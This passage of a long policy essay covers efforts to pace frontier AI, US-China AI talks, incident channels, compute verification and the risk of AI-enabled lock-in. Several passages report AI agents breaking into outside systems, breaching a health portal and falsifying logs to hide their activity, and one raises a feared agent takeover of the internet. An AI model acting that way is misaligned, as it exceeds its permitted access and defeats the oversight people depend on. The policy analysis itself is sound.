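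The signers' seniority made the letter unusual. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would help create common knowledge that the industry may need to coordinate. A public letter from competitors' senior staff is better evidence of worry than a private conversation. However, signing it required little of them, because it commits no company to anything.

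On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow down now. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a more capable group of agents, as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face breach, could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Il Foglio objects that he never explains how he arrived at that forecast.

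Amodei thought proposals to pause AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
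2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Qubit's Hungarian-language article *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports that they could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company could redact passages that were sensitive for security, legal or business reasons. The business exception could allow extensive redactions, since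 Anthropic's main asset is its training methods.

OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace itself and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors but warned against letting a few companies control AI, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Altman's quick reply is the clearest case in 2026 of one company matching another's restraint. But admitting evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so it is only a small test of whether rivals will match larger sacrifices.

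### Is the plan self-serving?

David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser, accused the companies of trying to form a cartel. Amodei had named METR as a suitable evaluator, but Sacks said it was not independent because of its links with Anthropic's investors and staff. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which reports his remarks, argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits while a start-up cannot. Il Foglio calls this raising rivals' costs: a restriction that Anthropic accepts voluntarily becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else.

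In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that an unregulated race for market share is dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slower pace. A company in the lead gains if everybody slows down, because its competitors have less chance to overtake it.

These critics give good reason to examine who would write the rules, but a rule can benefit Anthropic and still make AI safer. Their most practical objection is about evaluators. An evaluator has a reason to avoid offending a developer that chose it and can end the arrangement, whoever the evaluator's donors are. A public agency could remove much of that pressure by assigning evaluators and paying them from a levy on the whole industry.

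Amodei has since answered some of the criticism. His November proposals would apply only to companies at the frontier, and he wrote that regulation should not free them from civil liability, a subject Townhall had accused him of leaving out. But a start-up would still lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. If rival carmakers agreed to delay their new models, a court could treat them as a cartel, because buyers would have to wait longer for better cars. Holland & Knight warns that prosecutors or private plaintiffs could similarly describe an AI pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had raised the same problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause.

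Existing exemptions, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers some joint research, give the companies only partial protection. In December 2024, federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on which collaborations between competitors were legally safe, and they had issued no replacement by early August 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Even shared safety standards carry some legal risk, since a company that helps set a threshold also influences when its competitors may release their models.

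Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits on pace (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the biggest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Altman replied to Amodei that companies could begin without an exemption or new legislation.

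Altman is right about steps that a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators or publishing its safety methods. But he does not solve the problem of joint limits, which matter most when restraint is expensive. A public promise to slow down if others do might also worry a cautious lawyer, because it could look like an invitation to make an illegal agreement. Legislation would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies would not need an agreement among themselves if Congress told every developer to wait, for example, 60 days.

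### Since October

Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. On 30 November Amodei announced the delay in pretraining, which he might extend. He said no incident had prompted it. He also paused new frontier releases until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

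Anthropic now also waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones, except for safety research. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days and let an expert agency extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from growing out of control.

The wait slows research more when a company produces new models more often. If a developer had a better model every 120 days (an invented figure), its researchers would be without the newest model for about 12 percent of the time under a 14-day wait, and 75 percent under a 90-day wait. Progress would slow by less than these percentages because they could keep working with the previous model. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, relays a Reuters comment that Anthropic's own wait is far shorter than the one Amodei proposes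 for everybody. One would expect this gap if Amodei believes that a company acting alone can exercise only a little restraint.

AI developers kept releasing frontier models through the autumn. Anthropic released two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, the same month it went public. OpenAI also continued its releases, according to the Bulgarian-language report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors did not punish the company. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a longer pause would cost.

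### What can outsiders see, change or stop?

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend on the choices of its builders and of the societies that govern it. According to Diario TI, he argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. The table compares his proposed law with existing arrangements.

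| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | What they can change | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Training and safety practices | What the company can be persuaded to change | Nothing |
| White House accord of September 2026 | What companies choose to show | What companies accept | Nothing without their consent |
| California's and New York's disclosure rules | Safety plans and summaries of test results | Missing or inadequate disclosures | Nothing through disclosure alone |
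| The EU's AI Act | Documents and, for an evaluation, the model itself | Safeguards against serious risks | Sale or supply of a model in the EU |
| Amodei's proposed US law | Risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | How soon a new model may assist AI research | Training, internal use or release |

The White House accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. The accord can still be useful if companies fear the embarrassment of breaking a promise to the president. But that fear depends on how much he cares about the promise, and Trump has repeatedly refused to slow the industry down.

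California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and their test results, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Illinois has added an audit law. An auditor can discover that a company isn't following its published plan, which someone who only reads the plan can't. But to halt a training run, someone with legal authority would have to act on the audit's findings.

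The European Commission has had such authority over general-purpose models since August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model with the help of independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, have it withdrawn, or fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are strongest over access to the European market. A company could keep a model out of Europe and still use it for research in California, where the danger of runaway automation would be much the same.

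The US government can also act forcefully without a general AI law. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that this was one of two interventions that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models. An order like this can stop a company within hours, but developers can't plan around an unpublished standard, and the public can't judge whether the government applied it fairly.

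Amodei's proposal would reach furthest into development, because regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. He has not said what levels of capability should trigger a block and would leave that decision to an expert agency. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a technology entrepreneur, who objects that this makes the regulator the single point of failure. Le Pogam says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who would control it. Published criteria, appeals to a court and oversight by Congress would reduce that danger, but each would also slow the regulator.

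Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a law, but Trump could veto it. Even if Trump signed one, Amodei would slow American companies only as far as their lead over China allows. A longer slowdown would require China to slow down too.

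## Can rival states agree on limits and check them?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep discussing the risks. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, but they set no limit on how fast or how far either country may develop AI. Neither government has explained how it would check the promises made so far.

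### Three meetings, two accounts

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A relationship of "strategic stability", announced alongside trade deals | "Strategic stability" as a doctrine for the relationship |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | A channel for AI incidents and a "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Shenzhen, November | In spoken remarks, "joint guardrails" on AI and human involvement in military decisions | An action plan for strategic stability, closer coordination on AI risks, and AI always under human control |

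The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) begins its list of results from May with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts and concludes that Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine. She calls the result a "mutually useful ambiguity". Both leaders could claim success, but each could later accuse the other of breaking a promise the other never thought he had made. Fudan University (2026) offered a more hopeful Chinese assessment, saying the summit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

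US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan a few days before the September summit, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the latest round of trade talks had included the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (Securities Times, 2026, in Chinese). Officials had already held separate AI talks in Geneva in 2024.

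At the summit, both governments announced the channel and a further exchange in November. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry continued to use "AI" in the passages quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

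The Shenzhen accounts are harder to compare, because the United States had not published one when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. The American version comes mostly from remarks to journalists. On 20 November, the day after the meeting, Trump said that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His remarks are compatible with his rejection of "globalist regulation" a day earlier if he objects to rules made by many countries but would accept a deal between two.

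Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether the broader agreement would require a commander to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole.

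### What the action plan covers

The planned action plan on "strategic stability" covers the whole US-China relationship, though the phrase may suggest arms control. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi spoke about trade, illegal drugs, migration, online fraud and Taiwan as well as AI, according to Global Times (2026). Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the newspaper that how the US handles Taiwan directly affects strategic stability. China's commerce ministry also uses the phrase when it objects to trade restrictions, as in Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*.

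American officials also use "strategic stability" broadly. In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was seeking strategic stability and not "the strangulation of China". The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that he also insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region. A Chinese official who takes strategic stability to mean parity would see those two aims as contradictory.

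Military talks come closer to the narrow meaning of the term. In November, defence officials from both countries met in Washington to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai to discuss unsafe encounters. A memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

Negotiating AI together with Taiwan and tariffs lets the two governments trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. China might accept inspections in return for access to chips, for example. But a quarrel about Taiwan could also end the AI talks.

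It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. United Daily News's Chinese-language report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* said the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but there appears to be no public account of a meeting. The incident channel was not yet operating in mid-November, and senior officials were still relying on direct contact with each other, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

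The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's Russian-language report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting since May.

### Chips and the price of restraint

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. Chinese firms had been using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, exporters now need a licence to send these chips to Brazil or to four South-East Asian countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. Companies based in the United States are exempt.

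China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But China later extended its suspension of some mineral export controls until 27 January 2027, according to VietnamPlus' report *Trung Quốc kêu gọi Mỹ "duy trì sự phát triển ổn định"* (2026). Trump also put off tougher chip limits. Both governments are holding back some of their strongest measures, but the wider tariff truce runs only until 10 January, and the new Congress may demand stricter controls.

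China Daily's Chinese-language editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accuses Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. It calls for putting cooperation first and keeping competition within bounds. Trump sees no reason to share what the United States has. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September, according to CBS News.

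American officials kept chip controls out of the September AI talks, which probably made the talks easier to start but also ruled out the concession that might matter most to China. If both countries froze their AI development while the chip controls stayed in place, China would be accepting second place for as long as the freeze lasted. In RAND's model of the race, anything that makes second place worse gives a country more reason to accelerate.

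Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve AI discussions with China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. Both could be right, since the leading country gives up little by talking about risks, but either side could lose a great deal under a binding limit.

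Several Chinese specialists also reject a general slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of a national AI advisory committee, said development matters most. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish-language report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said AI had already begun to improve itself, but he too did not want to slow development.

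These are second-hand reports of individual opinions, but they suggest which limits Beijing might accept. Gao's exception covers much of what worries Dario Amodei about automated AI research, and an incident channel would need compulsory reports like Gong's.

### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese hospital's network. For a warning to work, the company must notice and tell its government, American officials must decide that the incident is serious enough to report, and someone in Beijing must receive the warning and believe it.

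Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, companies may not even detect incidents soon enough to report them. Anthropic took about three months to discover that its models had broken into outside systems, so the US government could not have warned anyone during that time. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, which is far too long in a crisis.

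The two governments would also have to agree on a threshold for warnings. Triolo expects that a warning could be triggered when an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan has in mind serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's lower threshold, a warning might arrive while there was still time to act, whereas under Chan's it might arrive after the hospital was already offline. But the lower threshold would also produce many more warnings, and each would reveal something about a company's weaknesses.

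Each side also needs someone who will answer. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Getting through may be difficult. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Beijing sees infighting in Washington and does not know whom to talk to.

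Journalists often call the planned channel a hotline, after the teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive, and the new link removed that delay. In the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to a damaged US ship and not joining the fighting.

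Johnson knew where his aircraft were going and why, but in an AI incident, the government sending the message may not know what the agent is trying to do, how many copies exist or whether anyone has stopped them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs to hide their activity. A faster connection would not fix these problems, nor would it stop a government from launching a deliberate cyberattack and claiming that an agent had escaped.

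The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is a closer precedent. After the explosion at Chernobyl, the Soviet government kept quiet until instruments in Sweden detected the radiation two days later. The convention requires states to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and other countries' instruments may expose a state that stays silent. Escaped agents may leave traces too, but these may not show which country the agents came from or whether anyone sent them. To be believed, a government might have to share a company's internal records. Triolo therefore thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

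### How could each side check a limit?

A limit on development requires more than warnings, because each country needs evidence that the other is complying before anything goes wrong. The easiest thing to measure is probably computing power. The amount of computation in a training run is:

number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds

Suppose, for illustration, that the two countries ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at the limit would take about 29 million chip-days, or 290,000 chips running for 100 days. A country with 10,000 hidden chips would need almost eight years to reach the limit, but with 100,000 it would need less than ten months. Inspections could therefore still work if they missed a few thousand chips, but not if they missed 100,000.

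Rival states would begin by counting the most advanced chips. Very few factories can make them, so inspectors could register each chip there and track it to a data centre. They would also have to find chips that companies had already sold or smuggled. Export controls may make this count harder. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent says that Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia chips they may still buy while China builds its own chip industry. Inspectors could count Chinese-made chips reliably only if China let them into its factories.

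The next step is to find out what the registered chips are doing, and the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in 2023. Each chip would occasionally store a short code calculated from the data of the model it was training. Even a small change to the data would produce a different code, and nobody could reconstruct the model from the code. The developer would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the stored codes and repeat short stretches of the run to see whether the results matched the developer's record.

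The sample could be fairly small. If 1 percent of the registered chips had done secret work, checking 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. But the inspectors would need access to valuable models and data to repeat the training, so they would have to work in a building that both sides trusted. They would also have to allow for small differences in the results, because different machines round numbers differently. Sampling would also miss any unregistered chips.

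Hardware guarantees would build part of the agreement into the chips. A protected circuit could stop a chip from working in a large group unless it held a valid licence, which officials from both countries would have to renew. A trusted computer could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. This test would not show what the chip is computing.

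These guarantees must also hold when a chip's owner tries to defeat them. A state can take apart a chip it possesses, and chips without the protected circuit will keep working for years. Beijing would also probably distrust a licence system designed only by Americans and regard it as a remote off switch. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market, though Nvidia denied there were any. Engineers from both countries would have to examine the design and the finished chips.

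The methods suit some limits much better than others.

| Possible limit | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum size of a training run | Chips, electricity use and training records | Hidden chips and more efficient methods |
| Safety tests before release | The model's answers in a secure room | Abilities the tests do not reveal, or later changes to the model |
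| A wait before new models assist AI research | Computer logs and interviews with staff | A copy in use somewhere else |
| Human approval of major military operations | Written procedures and exercises | Whether an officer used any judgement, or approval rules that change in wartime |

The agreement on military decisions that Bessent claimed belongs in the last row, the hardest to verify, because an officer who studies every target could leave the same signature as one who approves each recommendation within a second.

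A cap on training computation would also weaken over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a training run at the cap could produce a model that would originally have needed eight times as much computation. The two governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each time they would negotiate again about who was ahead.

### Two tests from arms control

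The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that rivals can check a strict limit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases at short notice. American inspectors lived near a missile factory at Votkinsk for years and could examine shipments leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

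The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. Even inspectors would have struggled to detect violations, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and fits inside an ordinary building.

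Large training runs are more like missiles, because they depend on specialised products from a few factories and happen at sites that are hard to hide. Finished models are more like germs, because they are easy to copy and have both peaceful and harmful uses. The comparison suggests that states could verify a cap on the largest training runs but would have trouble verifying most rules about what people do with a model.

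The United States and the Soviet Union could give up the missiles banned by the 1987 treaty because they had other nuclear weapons and no civilian use for those missiles. AI chips in data centres also serve hospitals and banks, so inspectors would have to separate permitted from forbidden work on the same machines, which is much more intrusive than counting missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan also wanted the agreement enough to admit each other's inspectors, whereas Donald Trump does not want to open American AI to China.

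### Countries outside a two-power deal

AI incidents also affect countries outside the talks. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal, and Australia would not have received a warning through a channel between the United States and China. Singapore has a similar problem with chip rules. On 15 November the State Department announced that Singapore and eight other partners had joined an American declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The next day the Commerce Department added Singapore to the list of countries that need licences for advanced chips.

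That declaration commits its signatories to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, but it is not an agreement to limit AI. China's foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings". China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters, and a year later it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The foreign ministry says the United Nations should play the central role but that China is also willing to continue its dialogue with Washington, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026).

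International bodies with more members are likely to have weaker powers. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, which give smaller countries a voice, but neither can inspect a data centre or halt a training run. An organisation based in Shanghai might include many countries that the American declaration leaves out, but the United States and its allies would be reluctant to let it inspect their laboratories.

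Still, the two powers would need other governments' help to count chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from Taiwan. In a joint statement with China, the Netherlands supported stronger multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to United Daily News' Chinese-language report *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI*. Inspections in Taiwan would be more delicate, because Beijing claims the island and would object to any arrangement that treated Taiwan's government as sovereign. Counting chips at the factories would therefore depend on the dispute over Taiwan, which is the one most likely to disrupt relations between the two powers.

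Other countries might also refuse limits that the United States and China drew up. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons and asked all others to forgo them. Most countries eventually joined, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. India called the treaty discriminatory, stayed out and tested a nuclear device in 1974. An AI agreement that reserved the most capable systems for two countries would need to offer the others something comparable, such as access to those systems and a role in inspections.

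## Could a stable order be a bad one?

Suppose the United States and China agreed on limits to AI, and the agreement held for a century. It might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also protect two governments that their citizens would prefer to replace. A stable order preserves whatever it contains, including injustice and error. In the past, even the harshest regimes ended or softened because rulers died, subjects revolted, officials lost faith in the cause or foreign armies invaded. If advanced AI removed those causes of change, a bad order could last permanently, a danger known as lock-in.

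Stability in the narrow sense is less threatening, because it means only that no state gains by striking first. Citizens may still change their government. But peace among the great powers shields a bad regime from military defeat, which is how Nazi Germany ended. An order can also preserve mistakes that its rulers sincerely believe are right. If the European powers of 1750 had been able to lock in their moral beliefs, they would have made slavery permanent.

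### How totalitarian regimes have ended

Totalitarian states demand complete obedience from their people. They killed over 100 million people in the twentieth century, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether only luck kept these states from lasting longer. Hitler's regime fell after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

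Caplan thinks such a regime lasts only if each leader's successor shares the founder's beliefs. But a regime that competes with freer countries has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders see abroad makes them doubt their own system. He concludes in a 2005 Econlib post that the great dangers are any technology that solves the problem of succession and any political movement towards world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison.

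Bryan Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges within the next thousand years, and then lasts at least another thousand, at 5 percent. He admits that this involves guesswork, and he tells readers of Econlib (2008) not to worry about it. He made the estimate long before AI could do much of a government official's work.

Succession may matter less than Caplan believes. An analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If so, most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging, and a regime would have to deal with those too in order to last.

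### How AI could keep a regime in power

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. The table lists the paper's main mechanisms alongside the causes that have ended or changed past regimes.

| Cause of change | Example | How AI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
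| Death of a leader | China after Mao | Officials that do not age, with copies in many places |
| Revolt or mutiny | Romania's army joining the protesters in 1989 | Automated soldiers and police |
| Drift in beliefs | Soviet officials' loss of faith | Repeated tests, and resets to an earlier version |
| Foreign intervention | The defeat of Germany in 1945 | A worldwide institution with no rivals |
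| New technology | Printing and the spread of Protestantism | Control over research, or an end to it |

A founder today can leave written instructions, but later generations will reinterpret them. An AI system could learn the founder's aims in far more detail and apply them to cases the founder never imagined. To keep experience from changing the system's views, the institution could start a fresh copy for each hard decision and tell it only what it needs to know.

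It could also let several copies vote. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of departing from the founder's aims, and the copies' errors are independent. The chance that a majority of three goes wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000. But voting does not help against a flaw that all the copies share, and copies of one system probably share many flaws.

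Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing values and defending the institution solid, but they are less sure that AI systems' goals would never drift. A cautious regime could lower that risk by banning any philosophy, or even any new technology, that might cause drift, so rulers willing to give up progress would find it easier to make their order permanent.

The argument also depends on two large assumptions. Somebody must have learned to make AI reliably pursue a chosen goal, and one institution or alliance must already dominate the world. Alignment would be somewhat easier than usual for such an institution, because it would need only human-level AI and could ban competitors, so its own systems could be slow and expensive. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lock-in is feasible.

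They do give reasons to take it seriously as a forecast. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will probably enter one eventually. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance over a thousand years is 63 percent. Leaders might also build very stable institutions without wanting them to last forever. If AI compressed decades of upheaval into a single year, rulers who only wanted to be safe for the rest of their lives would need much stronger institutions than today's. Once they had built those, making them last for centuries might take little extra effort.

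AI could help rivals keep a bargain. Two governments could jointly design AI systems and give them the power to enforce a compromise. This would address the lack of trust that weakens every offer to the loser of the race. But if the terms turned out to be unjust, neither government could correct them unless the two had agreed at the start on a way to do so.

### The danger of too little order

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes the opposite danger. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, but Bostrom imagines a world where physics allowed anyone to build one from glass, metal and a battery. In that world, a few people bent on destruction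 could have ruined many cities before any government worked out how to stop them.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls an event devastating if it kills at least 15 percent of the world's population or cuts global output by more than half for over a decade.

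Ordinary policing would not be enough against a weapon that anybody could make. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and that no punishment would deter them. One in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000, and if the police stopped 99.9 percent of them, eight would still succeed. He therefore imagines a "freedom tag", a collar fitted with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear while AI watches for suspicious acts. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

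Strong global governance would be necessary too, because a single state without such policing could shelter the attackers. States themselves might also face a technology that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. Bostrom gives the race to superintelligence as a possible real example.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He also says he has not weighed the case against surveillance and world governance, and acknowledges that this case could be strong. A government that built the system and promised to use it sparingly would have created "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only have to switch the system on. He replies that nobody can build such a system overnight, and that one designed in calm times might be less dangerous than one built in a panic.

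The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* disputes the argument on the grounds that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not guaranteed. Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government that turns totalitarian.

Bostrom's definition of devastation also complicates the trade-off, because it includes disasters from which humanity could recover. Suppose, with invented figures, that universal surveillance cut the chance of such a disaster this century from 20 to 5 percent but raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 1 to 4 percent. This would be worthwhile only if permanent tyranny were less than five times as bad as the disaster. People who care most about the long-term future would probably reject it, because a civilisation could recover from the disaster but by definition could not escape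 a permanent tyranny.

### Who could hold a singleton to account?

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making power at the highest level. This power must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone enforces. A country that won lasting dominance through AI might also create one.

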